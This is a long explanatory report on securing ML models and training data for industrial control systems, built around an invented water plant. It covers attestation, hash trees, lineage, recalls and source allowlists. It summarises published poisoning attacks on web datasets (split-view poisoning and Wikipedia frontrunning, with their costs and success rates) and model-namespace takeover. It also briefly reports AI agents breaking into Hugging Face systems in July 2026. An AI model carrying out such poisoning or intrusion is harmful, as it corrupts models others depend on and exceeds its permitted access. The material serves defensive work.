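Oster and Wise say that The Update Framework alone would give weaker protection offline. Uptane repositories often keep old, exploitable versions for as long as some device still runs them. Without a separate offline list, a device could accept one of those versions unless somebody regularly removed them. The offline list can also have its own expiry date. Oster and Wise suggest that two weeks could suit technicians who download updates often, while packages for the general public might need a year or more.

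An isolated device may not have the correct date. The rules let it use the latest time that a trusted source has confirmed. Suppose that was 1 March, and the offline list for version 12 expired on 1 June. If an attacker delivers version 12 in August, the device still uses the March date and accepts the expired list. The counter blocks version 12 if the device already has version 13, but if the station missed that update, the device cannot detect the problem. A clock that runs fast makes the device reject good updates as expired.

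A device can still use expired records to check for rollback. VMware describes a test for The Update Framework's reference software that confirms the device does this with an expired timestamp file. The check matters at a station that nobody has visited for months, where all the stored records may be out of date.

An outdated revocation list can also let a malicious model through. Suppose a thief copies the vendor's signing key and signs a malicious version 14. The vendor revokes the key two days later, but the town updates the station's list only every three months. Until the next update, the package can pass the signature, version number and expiry date checks. The hash registry blocks it because nobody at the town has approved its digest. But if the package reached the town by the normal route and passed its tests, the town would approve the digest and the registry would no longer block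 it. The staging machine should therefore fetch a fresh revocation list for every delivery.

### After installation

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time the model is used, which at the pumping station includes every restart after a power cut. The program should read each file into memory once, hash that copy and load the model from it. If the program hashes the file on disk and then reads the disk again to load it, an intruder can swap the file between the two reads.

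The detector may then run for months without reloading. Hashing the files on disk every night will catch an edited settings file but miss a change to weights already in memory. The town could also run the detector on a fixed test sequence each day and compare the scores with those recorded at approval. A mismatch would reveal many kinds of damage, although a careful attacker could alter the weights without changing those scores. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and keeping a known good state, so operators can tell when to restore from a backup.

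All these checks depend on the software that performs them, so an intruder who controls the edge device's operating system can make every check report a match. *Secure boot* makes that harder. A small program fixed in the chip holds a public key, or the digest of one, and uses it to check the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chain often stops there, so the plant needs to find out whether it extends to the detector's program and model files. Even a complete chain shows only that each part had an acceptable signature at start-up. Unless the device also checks version numbers, an attacker could start it with an old, vulnerable operating system that the manufacturer signed.

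*Remote attestation* lets another machine check what the device loaded. Before each component runs, the device computes its digest and adds it to a register in a security chip:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, gives a different final value. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. A server at the plant sends the device a random number, and the chip signs that number together with R. The random number shows that the answer is new, and the server compares R with the expected value for version 13. This works without the internet if the server already has the chip's public key.

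An attestation result is strong evidence about what the device loaded, as long as the measurements include the model and settings. If they cover only the operating system, the result is the same whether the device is running version 12 or version 13 of the model. Attestation also doesn't show what happened in memory after loading, and a correctly attested detector can still receive false readings from the level sensor. Many older controllers have no security chip, so the plant may be able to attest only the newer computers around them.

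### Keys that have to last for decades

A controller that stays in service for 15 years may still be running after its vendor has changed its signing keys or gone out of business. The Update Framework handles key changes by requiring each new root file to have enough signatures from both the previous file's keys and its own. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the vendor has to supply at least two from the old set and three from the new. A device that has been in a storeroom for eight years can work through the root files one by one until it reaches the current keys, even if the intermediate files have expired, as long as the vendor has kept every file.

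This stops working if an attacker steals enough root keys to meet the required number. The Update Framework then calls for delivering new root keys through a separate channel and, to be safe, assuming that the attacker has already taken over affected machines. For the town, that would mean visiting every station and rebuilding every device. The town should ask the vendor how many people hold root keys and whether they keep the keys offline.

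A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including the three schemes that The Update Framework recommends, although its specification permits others. An attacker could then forge the signatures of old keys and create a false chain of root files. The vendor therefore has to move its devices to quantum-resistant keys while the old signatures are still reliable.

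In August 2024, NIST published two general-purpose standards for quantum-resistant signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Their main practical drawback is signature size. A signature from Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, takes 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, and the smallest version of SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, takes 7,856. Either is negligible beside a model file of several megabytes. They are harder to fit on a small controller, which must hold both the signature and the checking program in memory, and they are impractical for protection messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

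An older family of hash-based signatures, which NIST approved in 2020, suits firmware because small devices can check the signatures fairly easily. However, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring the signing machine from a backup could make it reuse a key and let an attacker forge signatures.

Some controllers have the key and signature method fixed in the chip, so the plant can't upgrade them. A more powerful computer on site could check the vendor's new signature and send the approved digest to the controller, using a secret key shared by the two machines. Hash functions and shared-key methods resist attacks by quantum computers much better. The controller would depend on that computer, which would need at least as much protection as the registry.

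### When a check fails

If a new package fails its check at installation, the device should refuse it and keep running the approved model. The Update Framework requires that a device still be able to update after a failed update. If the stored model fails its check when the device restarts, the device should try a second approved copy and, if that fails too, return the process to conventional control. If a check fails while a model is directing equipment, an abrupt stop could be dangerous, so operators need a tested way to hand over to conventional control at a safe moment.

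Keeping the last approved model can conflict with rollback protection. When the town installs version 13, the previous approved model is version 12, which misses slow overflows. The device should therefore keep two copies of version 13, or fall back to an older version that the town has retested. CISA wants operators' safety and incident procedures to include ways to bypass or replace an AI system, and it wants operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

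Whether to block a model after a failed check depends on the cost of doing without it. Let D be the cost of blocking it, B the damage a tampered model would cause, and p the chance that the failure reflects real tampering. Blocking is cheaper on average when

pB > D

This example uses an invented figure of $50,000 for B. If the pumping station has a working high-level alarm, losing the detector might cost $1,000, so blocking makes sense when p is above 2%. If the model controls the pump and has no fallback, a shutdown might cost $40,000, so blocking makes sense only when p is above 80%. A reliable fallback that cuts this cost to $2,000 lowers the threshold to 4%. The town will rarely know p accurately, but with a good fallback it can still afford strict checking.

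An attacker who can't forge a signature can still exploit strict checking by damaging every package in transit, so that the device rejects them all and the station is left with an ageing detector. The device should raise an alarm whenever it refuses an update, and the town should limit how long the old model may run.

False alarms are the other danger. *Application Whitelisting*, a set of teaching notes on industrial systems, warns that a badly configured allowlist can block critical process software. NCCIC suggests that critical processes may need an alert mode, in which the security software asks the user whether to run an unlisted program. This can work in a staffed control room, but the pumping station has nobody to answer the prompt at night, so the town has to decide beforehand what the device will do without an answer. If the model is an anomaly detector that only raises alarms, the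 device should block the unapproved model and leave the PLC and the ordinary high-level alarm running.

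## How can training data be traced back to its sensors?

The checks at the pumping station confirm which detector is running, but they don't cover the readings it was trained on. To trace those readings, the plant needs a record that starts near the sensor and continues through the historian, the export and the vendor's training run. A signature protects data only after it is signed, so the plant's operators have to decide how early in that sequence signing is practical.

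### Where to sign

The table compares five places where data can be signed. The risks in the last column accumulate, so a dataset signed only at export could contain any of the errors listed.

| Place of signing | What is protected afterwards | What could already be false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The digital reading, from the sensor's electronics onward | The measurement, if the sensor is dirty, badly calibrated or tampered with |
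| PLC | The value the PLC reports | The signal on the cable, its conversion to a number, or the PLC's program |
| Gateway | Traffic beyond the gateway | Messages between the PLC and the gateway |
| Historian | Stored records, from the time of signing | Messages on the way to the historian, and records edited before signing |
| Dataset export | The file on its way to the vendor | Records edited before export, and mistakes in preparing the file |

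Suppose the water in the tank stands at 4 metres and the historian holds a reading of 2.1 metres. If somebody tampered with the part of the sensor that measures the water, all five signatures would still be valid. If somebody altered the signal on the cable, only a signature made in the sensor could expose the change. If somebody edited Thursday's records on Saturday, the PLC's signature from Thursday would expose the edit, provided the historian had stored that signature with the reading.

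### Why most sensors cannot sign

Many level sensors send an electric current, not a message. In a common arrangement, 4 milliamps (mA) stands for the bottom of the sensor's range and 20 mA for the top. If the invented sensor covers 0 to 5 metres, a depth of 4 metres produces

4 + 16 × (4/5) = 16.8 mA

and a depth of 2.1 metres produces 10.72 mA. The PLC converts the current into a number. A current has no room for a signature, and anyone who can force it to 10.72 mA can make the PLC record 2.1 metres.

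Digital sensors are often no better. ISA (2018), the professional society that develops the IEC 62443 security standards for control systems, reported that those standards did not address the particular problems of level 0 and 1 devices. Control Global's *Cybersecurity regulations assume a security posture for Level 0 devices* reports that suppliers on an ISA task group later acknowledged that their older field devices could not meet the standard's component requirements. A separate ISA study found that a modern wired pressure transmitter, built for safety systems, also failed most of them.

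Joe Weiss, the consultant who wrote the article, has long campaigned on this issue, and his claim that level 0 devices have no authentication goes too far. WirelessHART, a radio standard for field instruments, authenticates messages with shared keys. This protects the radio link but doesn't leave a signature in the historian.

In Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), Weiss also describes a 2022 project at an unnamed large factory. The operators' screens showed normal performance, but measurements taken directly from the signal wires revealed failed sensors, misconfigured valves and badly running pumps. He says the screens had filtered out the faster changes in the signal. If a historian stores similarly filtered data, signing it preserves the filtered version, not the original signal.

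For most plants, the PLC is the earliest realistic place to sign sensor data. NSA's *Smart Controller Security in NSS*, a study of equipment for national security systems, describes newer controllers with much more processing power and built-in communications, but an older PLC may need a gateway to sign for it.

### What industrial protocols authenticate

OPC UA is a widely used standard for moving data between controllers, SCADA systems and historians. OPC Foundation's *Security reconciliation*, part of the specification, explains how OPC UA authenticates these systems. When two programs connect, each identifies itself with a certificate and the matching private key. They then agree on shared secret keys, which they use to sign every later message. Each message also carries a timestamp and a sequence number, so the recipient can detect when someone resends an old message. If a sequence number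 is missing, the recipient has to close the connection.

The historian can verify that a message signed with a shared key came from the PLC, because only those two systems have the key and the historian didn't write the message itself. An outside auditor can't be as sure, because the historian could have computed the same signature. The OPC Foundation presents signed messages as a defence against a sender who later denies having sent them, but messages signed with shared keys are weak evidence for anyone except the two parties.

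The protection is weaker still when one controller publishes readings to many recipients under a group key. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a controller and three operator screens. An intruder who takes over one screen can publish false readings that the other two screens can't distinguish from the controller's. Giving each screen its own key group with the controller solves this.

A plant that has bought OPC UA equipment may not be using these features, because products must include certain security features but the system owner decides whether to turn them on. PLCnext's *OPC UA client security*, a manual for one family of controllers, lists three modes: none, signing only, and signing with encryption. Provenance needs only signing. According to Help Net Security, many of the operators CISA interviewed thought secure communication meant encrypting everything, which they feared would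 make faults harder to trace. CISA advises them to sign OT traffic broadly and encrypt only where necessary, such as for passwords.

OPC UA secures messages between programs but leaves each program's developer to protect stored data. The 2026 edition of the corresponding European standard, listed by Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), keeps that limit. Modbus Security and CIP Security protect network connections, and DNP3 Secure Authentication lets a device demand proof of who sent a critical message, such as a command. None of these protocols shows whether someone later edited the data stored in the historian.

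### Sealing a year of readings

A single digest of the whole historian would change every time a reading arrived, and anyone checking one hour would need the entire database. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, avoids both problems.

The plant divides the record into hourly segments and hashes each one. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the *root*, is left:

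leafᵢ = H(0 ‖ segmentᵢ)

parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a digest inside the tree as a segment. The plant signs the root, which commits the plant to every hour of data.

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that the hour of data starting at 02:00 on 14 March belongs to the year's dataset. The plant supplies that hour's segment, its position, the signed root and one *sibling digest* for each step up the tree. The auditor hashes the segment, combines the result with the first sibling digest and hashes again, repeats this for each remaining sibling, and then checks whether the final digest matches the signed root.

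A year of 365 days has 8,760 hours. Since

2¹³ = 8,192 < 8,760 ≤ 16,384 = 2¹⁴

the proof needs at most 14 siblings. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces digests of 32 bytes, so these take up 14 × 32 = 448 bytes. In the tree design used by Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates, the first 8,192 hours of this dataset need all 14 siblings and the last eight need only 7.

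That design also suits a growing record. Each week the plant adds 168 segments and signs a new root. It can then prove to the vendor, with at most 15 digests, that the new tree contains all of the old one, unchanged. The vendor must keep last week's root to check this. Otherwise, an administrator who controlled both the historian and the signing key could rewrite March's data, rebuild the tree and sign the result undetected.

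The plant has to fix the data format before it computes any digests, because 2.4 and 2.40 are the same depth but give different digests. The format should specify signal names, units, decimal places and time zone. Coordinated Universal Time avoids days of 23 or 25 hours when the clocks change. If the historian received nothing for an hour, the plant should add a segment marked as empty, so that nobody can mistake a year with missing data for a shorter period.

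### Corrections and the joint advice

Some readings arrive late, for example when a radio link fails and the PLC sends its stored values the next morning. If the plant has already sealed the segment for the hour when the readings were taken, it should add the late values as a correction and leave the original segment unchanged.

NSA's joint guidance of May 2025 supports this approach. It recommends an append-only ledger, with the original data signed and each revision signed by the person who made it. Any lasting change should become a new entry that documents what changed. The vendor should verify the database's certificate when opening it for a training run. If the check fails, the vendor should abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications.

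The water plant can tolerate an aborted training run because it can keep using last week's detector for a short time. A certificate check may only show that the training program has reached the right database. To find out whether anyone has altered the data, the vendor also has to recompute the hash tree and compare its root with the one the plant signed.

NSA acknowledges that owners may need to delete old data, which conflicts with a ledger that only grows. With a hash tree, the plant can delete an old segment but keep its digest, so the rest of the tree can still be verified. Only someone with a copy of the deleted segment can then inspect it, and they can use the digest to prove that the copy is genuine.

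### From raw readings to a training set

The detector is rarely trained on the historian's readings exactly as stored. *Lineage* is the part of provenance that records how one dataset became another. The record of each step must include the digests of the input and output, the program and its settings, and the name of whoever ran it.

In the invented plant, one week of the level signal should contain 120,960 readings, one every 5 seconds. The network fails for 10 minutes, so 120,840 arrive. The vendor prepares these readings in four steps.

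**Resampling.** The vendor averages the readings over each minute, which gives 10,070 rows. Averaging can hide a short event. If eleven readings in a minute are 3.0 metres and one is 4.2, the average is only 3.1. The lineage record therefore has to state whether the program took the average, the maximum or the last reading.

**Gap filling.** The program estimates the 10 missing minutes by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, which brings the total to 10,080 rows. Each estimated row needs a flag because no sensor measured it. If the pump started and stopped during the gap, the straight line would not show it.

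**Removing maintenance data.** Engineers cleaned the tank for six hours, so the vendor removes 360 rows and keeps 9,720. The record should include the exact start and end times and the work order, because an insider could otherwise remove evidence of a fault and call it maintenance. The plant can compare the removed periods with its maintenance log.

If an engineer decides that a 20-minute alarm was harmless and relabels it from "fault" to "normal", the readings and their digest stay the same. The labels therefore need their own digest, and the record should keep the old label, the new one and the reason for the change.

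The plant can easily verify the first three steps by rerunning the program on the sealed readings and comparing digests, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. The program can't reproduce the engineer's judgement about the alarm, so a person has to review that judgement.

Reconstructing lineage afterwards is much less reliable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions research that uses AI models to fill in missing provenance, but warns that the models may hallucinate links or reinforce what the user already believes.

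### Linking the data to a model

An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact or machine. For one week's detector, the vendor could sign a list containing:

- the digests of the finished model files;
- the root of the plant's hash tree, the range of hours used, and the digests of the prepared dataset and its lineage record;
- the digests of the training program and the software libraries it used;
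- the settings, including the seed for any random choices;
- the digest of the starting weights, if training did not begin from scratch;
- the identity of the machine or service that did the training.

One signature over the whole list ties the data, code and settings to that model.

An in-toto statement can hold this list. Its *subject* gives the digests of the files it describes, and its *predicate* contains the claim about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate that records how a service built a piece of software. A vendor can treat training as a build, with the dataset and code as inputs and the settings as parameters. The in-toto and SLSA specifications are published and have established uses in software, but the vendor and plant would have to agree on how to record sensor data.

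The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for a standard that records the origin of photographs and video, has extended its approach to machine learning. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats datasets as "ingredients" of a model. Dataset formats have no place for an embedded manifest, so it goes in a separate file. C2PA recommends credentials for each partition of the data because an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data is divided between training and testing, or even the order in which it is used in training. The guidance leaves some areas unfinished, such as how to describe several models working together.

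*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is a newer proposal that is closer to the water plant's design. It builds a hash tree over the training documents and signs the root. A second signed record then ties the model's weights to the signed root. The format has no field for the training code or settings. It has a field for the result of a poisoning check, but a vendor could write "0 documents flagged" without running the check. The proposal was one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expired on 2 October 2026.

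### Does an attestation prove that the training happened?

Suppose the vendor receives the plant's sealed data but mistakenly trains on an old copy, then signs an attestation listing the correct root, program and settings. Every digest matches and the signature is valid, but the statement is false. An ordinary attestation records what the signer claims and makes the signer answerable for it, so better evidence has to come from something other than the vendor's word.

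The training service can write the attestation itself. At SLSA's third build level, the service must keep its signing key away from the job it is running, so an employee who controls the job can't simply forge the attestation. The plant still has to trust whoever runs the service.

Trusted hardware reduces that dependence by measuring the training program and signing the result, much as the edge device's security chip does for the software the device loads. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines such hardware with transparency logs and reports tests of a prototype on two machine-learning pipelines. TAP, another draft at the IETF, would bind an artifact to the attested environment that produced it. With either approach, the plant has to trust the chip maker, and the measured program has to hash the same data it trains on. If it hashes one file and trains on another, the record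 would be misleading even if the hardware worked perfectly.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* can prove, without revealing the private data, that a stated computation produced a given model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes them for adapting language models, but concedes that verifying the training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". If the level sensor gave false readings, even a perfect proof would show only that the vendor had trained correctly on them.

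The water plant's detector is small enough for a simpler test, in which an independent laboratory repeats the training with the same data, code, settings and seed. A matching model digest is strong evidence that the recorded inputs produce that model. The digests can differ even if the vendor is honest, because processors that add numbers in parallel can produce slightly different results each time. In that case, the laboratory would compare the two detectors' scores on the same test data and allow a small margin. Even a few repeats a year would discourage false attestations, since the vendor wouldn't know which weeks the plant would choose.

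### Recalling six weeks of false data

Suppose a plant trains a new detector from scratch each week on the latest eight weeks of data. At the end of week 26, the plant replaces its level sensor during routine maintenance. In week 30, the repair workshop discovers that someone had tampered with the old sensor, and other evidence shows that its readings were false from the start of week 21.

The plant first marks all 6 × 168 = 1,008 hourly segments from the six-week false period in its ledger. It keeps the original segments because investigators need to see what the vendor used.

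It then searches the attestations for every model that used those hours. Detector *k* learns from weeks *k* − 7 to *k*, so it includes false data if

k ≥ 21 and k − 7 ≤ 26

which means detectors 21 to 33. By the end of week 30, ten of those thirteen exist.

| Detector | Weeks of data | False weeks included |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13–20 | 0 |
| 21 | 14–21 | 1 |
| 26 | 19–26 | 6 |
| 30 | 23–30 | 4 |

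The last clean snapshot is the dataset for detector 20, covering weeks 13 to 20. The town removes detectors 21 to 30 from its hash registry, including the copies approved for the pumping station. Detector 20 would be a poor long-term solution because the process may have drifted in the ten weeks since. The vendor can instead train a replacement on weeks 17 to 20 and 27 to 30. No training sequence must span the gap between them, or the detector would learn a jump that never happened.

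As well as the detectors, the search should cover the alarm threshold and the scaling file, which the vendor may have calculated from the false readings, and any other model that may use the same level signal, such as one for pump maintenance. In *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) describes plans for a database that could be used to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset. It would combine model signatures, SLSA records and lists of components in GUAC, an open-source tool for searching such records. Until such a database is available, a plant may have to write its own search.

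More detectors would have to be recalled if each one starts from the previous week's weights. Every detector since week 21 would then descend from one trained on false data, even after that data had left the eight-week window. C2PA recommends recording the previous checkpoint as an ingredient of the next, which would reveal this descent. The vendor would have to restart training from detector 20 or from scratch.

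The vendor should recheck even weeks 27 to 30 with detector 20. If the affected detectors screened that data for normality before training, they may have let other anomalies into the training set. The vendor should investigate anything detector 20 flags, allowing for false alarms caused by drift.

All of this depends on knowing when the false readings began, which lineage can't establish. If the plant's last reliable evidence about the sensor is a calibration at the end of week 17, detector 17 is the last one it can treat as clean, and the plant should train the replacement on data from weeks 14 to 17 and 27 to 30.

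## What does a source allowlist keep out?

Lineage lets the town find every detector trained on a bad sensor's data, but only after that training has happened. A *source allowlist* works earlier by listing the suppliers, repositories or devices from which the plant may accept data or models. The plant refuses anything from elsewhere. The hash registry, by contrast, lists exact files.

A source allowlist keeps out models from unapproved sources, including those that staff try to bring in as a shortcut. If an engineer finds a free leak-detection model on a public website and tries to bring it in on a USB drive, the staging machine rejects it because the publisher isn't on the list, regardless of the model's quality. The allowlist can't detect a bad model from an approved source.

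### What can go on the list

| Entry | What it keeps out | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Models from companies the plant hasn't vetted | The supplier's staff, owners and subcontractors, and the models it builds on |
| Repository account | Other uploaders on the same site | The files in the account, and who controls it |
| Web domain | Other websites | Every file on the site, and who owns the domain |
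| Signing identity | Files that this identity didn't sign | What the identity signs, and who holds its key or login |
| Plant device | Readings from unlisted devices | The readings the device sends |
| Exact version, with its digest | Every other file, including other versions | Nothing in the file |

A broad entry can admit far more than the engineers intended. If the town approves Hugging Face's whole domain to download one model, it also approves the other 2 million or so models on the site. An intruder can claim a PLC's network address, so the entry for a PLC should name its certificate if it has one.

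A version number without a digest is weaker than it looks, because a publisher can replace the files and keep the number.

### Approving a name or approving a file

Let S be the list of approved sources. If the plant approves by name, it accepts file x from source s when

s ∈ S

If it approves by name and digest, it keeps a list A of approved pairs and accepts x only when

(s, H(x)) ∈ A

where H is the hash function. The first rule accepts files that nobody at the plant has seen, including files that don't exist yet. The second accepts only files that somebody at the plant has had the chance to examine.

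The content behind an approved link often changes for harmless reasons, such as a publisher correcting a mistake, shrinking an image or moving to a new server. It can also change because someone else now controls the link. The address looks the same in either case, so only checking the file against a digest recorded earlier will show that it has changed.

If a model is retrained weekly, approving it by digest requires a new allowlist entry every week. Listing the source by name is still useful because it determines who may submit a package for testing.

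### Poisoning a dataset through its links

A lot can go wrong when an allowlist approves large public image datasets by name. Because of storage cost, privacy and copyright, many maintainers publish only a list of captioned web links, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what an outsider with little money could do to a dataset of image links and captions. Their attacker controls the pictures at some of the links but can't edit the captions or add links. Because domain names are rented, someone else can take over a domain when its registration lapses and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users receive another.

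An estimate based on July 2023 prices put the cost of controlling at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 408 million, at $60 a year. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it was released. Collecting it had taken almost a year, and by then 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets. They served no poisoned pictures, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

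To test poisoning, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A second test, which aimed to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless image, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The $60 and the 60% come from different calculations. The $60 is the price of the cheapest domains, regardless of which pictures they host. The tested attack needed pictures with suitable captions, and the researchers allowed $1,000 to buy the domains hosting those. NSA combines the two calculations when it warns that "effective" poisoning can cost as little as $60.

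The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. But in LAION-400M they could check only a few thousand of more than 4 million domains with changed images, so they could have missed a small attack.

### What a digest costs

The fix is to publish a digest with each link and have the download program discard any picture that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added digests. The most popular download program also gained an option to check digests, which protects only users who turn it on. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no digests.

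Checking web data against its original digests discards many harmless files, because web content often changes for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with the same links in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Strict checking would therefore have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of them probably harmless. A looser comparison that tolerates resizing would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to pass it.

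As with the plant's own readings, a digest computed after the tampering does not help. Nobody saved the original image files of LAION-400M, according to the paper, so its digests were probably computed from a later copy.

Strict checking is much less disruptive for a plant, because a legitimate package should not change in transit and the operator can ask the vendor for another copy if one fails the check.

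### The Wikipedia estimate

Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its text for download. Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who could predict when an article would be copied could edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

The researchers used Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits themselves, to work out how accurately an outsider could have predicted when each article would be copied and how long editors took to undo changes. From this they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

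NSA repeats the figure as "as much as 6.5%", which makes it sound like a ceiling. The paper calls its analysis conservative because it allows only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts on a chosen article would do better. But the analysis also ignores bans on abusive accounts and limits on how fast one person can edit, and the researchers doubt that a real attacker would reach 6.5%. The figure is more useful as evidence that the timing was predictable than as a forecast of how much anyone would poison.

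The paper proposes copying articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles from a malicious edit, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. The paper estimates that moving from a 5-minute to a one-day window would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

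A plant can use the same idea with public models. If it waits a few weeks before approving a new version, other users have time to find and report a bad one. Waiting doesn't help with the town's own detector, because no one else uses it.

### Do these figures still matter to a plant?

The domain survey dates from 2022 and the prices from 2023. The share of domains for sale has probably not shrunk since then, because older datasets had more expired links. However, anyone who checks downloads against the newly published digests is now protected from the attack on those datasets.

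The Wikipedia estimate is more out of date, because it measures a system that ran twice a month. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now provides those snapshots monthly and directs users to a newer export. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes a move to new software that would let Wikimedia turn off the old process. Taking fewer snapshots wouldn't by itself remove the weakness, because the attack depends on predicting when the copying happens. Someone would have to measure the new system to know whether 6.5% is still about right.

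Neither attack can reach the town's anomaly detector, which learns only from the plant's own historian, so its allowlist of devices matters far more than any list of websites. Web data enters plants mainly through models that someone else trained. A vendor of inspection cameras, for example, may take a network trained on web images and train it further on pictures of the factory's products. Language models used in the business office also bring in web data. BERT, an early and widely used language model, got over 75% of its training words from Wikipedia.

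The NSA warns that bad data can affect any model built on a compromised model, but the size of that risk for a factory camera is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues tested their poisoned model directly, without retraining it on a narrow industrial task, so we can't assume their success rates apply to a model that has been retrained that way.

NSA also says that deciding which web domains to trust is "ad-hoc and insufficient" for data gathered by crawling the web. It suggests accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many different sites. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid it. Most plants will lack those resources, but they rarely need to crawl the web for training data, so they lose little by following this advice.

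### When someone else takes over the name

Model repositories have a problem similar to expired domains. Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that once an account is deleted, anyone can register its name. The new owner can publish a different model under the old name, and programs that fetch it by name will receive the replacement. SecurityWeek adds that models whose owner has moved to a new account name are also at risk.

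Suppose the pumping station's supplier is bought by a larger company and closes its account, but the town's allowlist still contains the account name. If a stranger later registers that name, the town's download script will fetch the stranger's model because the source still appears approved. If loading the file runs code, the stranger also gains access to the machine that loads it.

A plant can be exposed without using Hugging Face directly, because some cloud companies' model catalogues also fetch models by name. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still considers it a threat to any organisation that relies on names alone. Checking the file against a stored digest prevents the attack, because a substituted file won't match.

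A signing identity gives similar protection unless it also depends on a name that can lapse. Attackers have used expired domains to take over their email addresses. If the town identifies its vendor by an email address, whoever buys the vendor's old domain might be able to get a valid certificate for that address. The town should therefore remove a vendor's identity when the vendor closes or changes its name.

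### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Attackers can also break into an approved source without taking over its name. In July 2026, AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported finding no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. Schneier (2026) later wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other public models or datasets. Neither account reports that any hosted model or dataset was altered.

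Finding no evidence of tampering provides less assurance than verifying every file. A plant that had stored digests of its approved models could check for itself whether those models had been tampered with.

### Models the operator never approved

Some models reach the plant inside other products. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Suppose a bottling factory buys a camera that spots badly fitted caps. The factory has approved the camera maker, but the maker built its model on a pretrained network from a public repository. Neither the network nor the person who uploaded it appears on the factory's allowlist. If the camera downloads its own updates, they may also bypass the staging machine.

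A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) can show some of this. It lists the components in a product, usually with each one's name, supplier, version and dependencies. CISA advises operators to ask vendors for an SBOM and for details of the supply chain of any AI models in the product, including where the models are hosted.

According to CISA, the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software. A minimal SBOM could identify the machine-learning library in the bottling factory's camera, which helps when someone finds a flaw in that library, but it need not identify the model's training data. *A Shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, discusses additional elements for describing AI systems. CISA calls these elements "potential", so a buyer who wants them has to ask. For the camera, the most useful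 additions would be the pretrained network's exact version and digest, the datasets used to train it, and the name of whoever trained it further.

Anyone in the supply chain could have written or edited an unsigned SBOM. A reseller could delete the line for the pretrained network, and the factory would have no way to tell. The SBOM might also describe an older version of the camera. A signature from the camera maker would expose the deletion, and if the signed SBOM includes the product's digest, the factory can also confirm that it describes the version received.

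Even a signed SBOM may be incomplete, because the camera maker might not know what its own supplier used. If the SBOM gives a digest for each component and the factory can read the camera's files, it can check the files against the digests. Manufacturers often encrypt their devices' software, and then the factory has to rely on the maker or an independent laboratory with access.

NSA suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate. NSA also suggests that suppliers provide test results for their filtering methods, which would give buyers evidence to examine.

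### How long should the list be?

A short allowlist is easier to maintain because each source needs a contract, someone to contact and a check that its name still belongs to the same organisation. However, models often benefit from varied data, which a longer list can provide. A detector trained on one plant's data may have had no examples of a fault that is common at another.

The security trade-off is less obvious. Suppose each possible data source independently has a hypothetical 2% chance of being compromised, and a compromised source supplies only poisoned data.

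| | One source | Six equal sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any poisoned data | 2% | 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11% |
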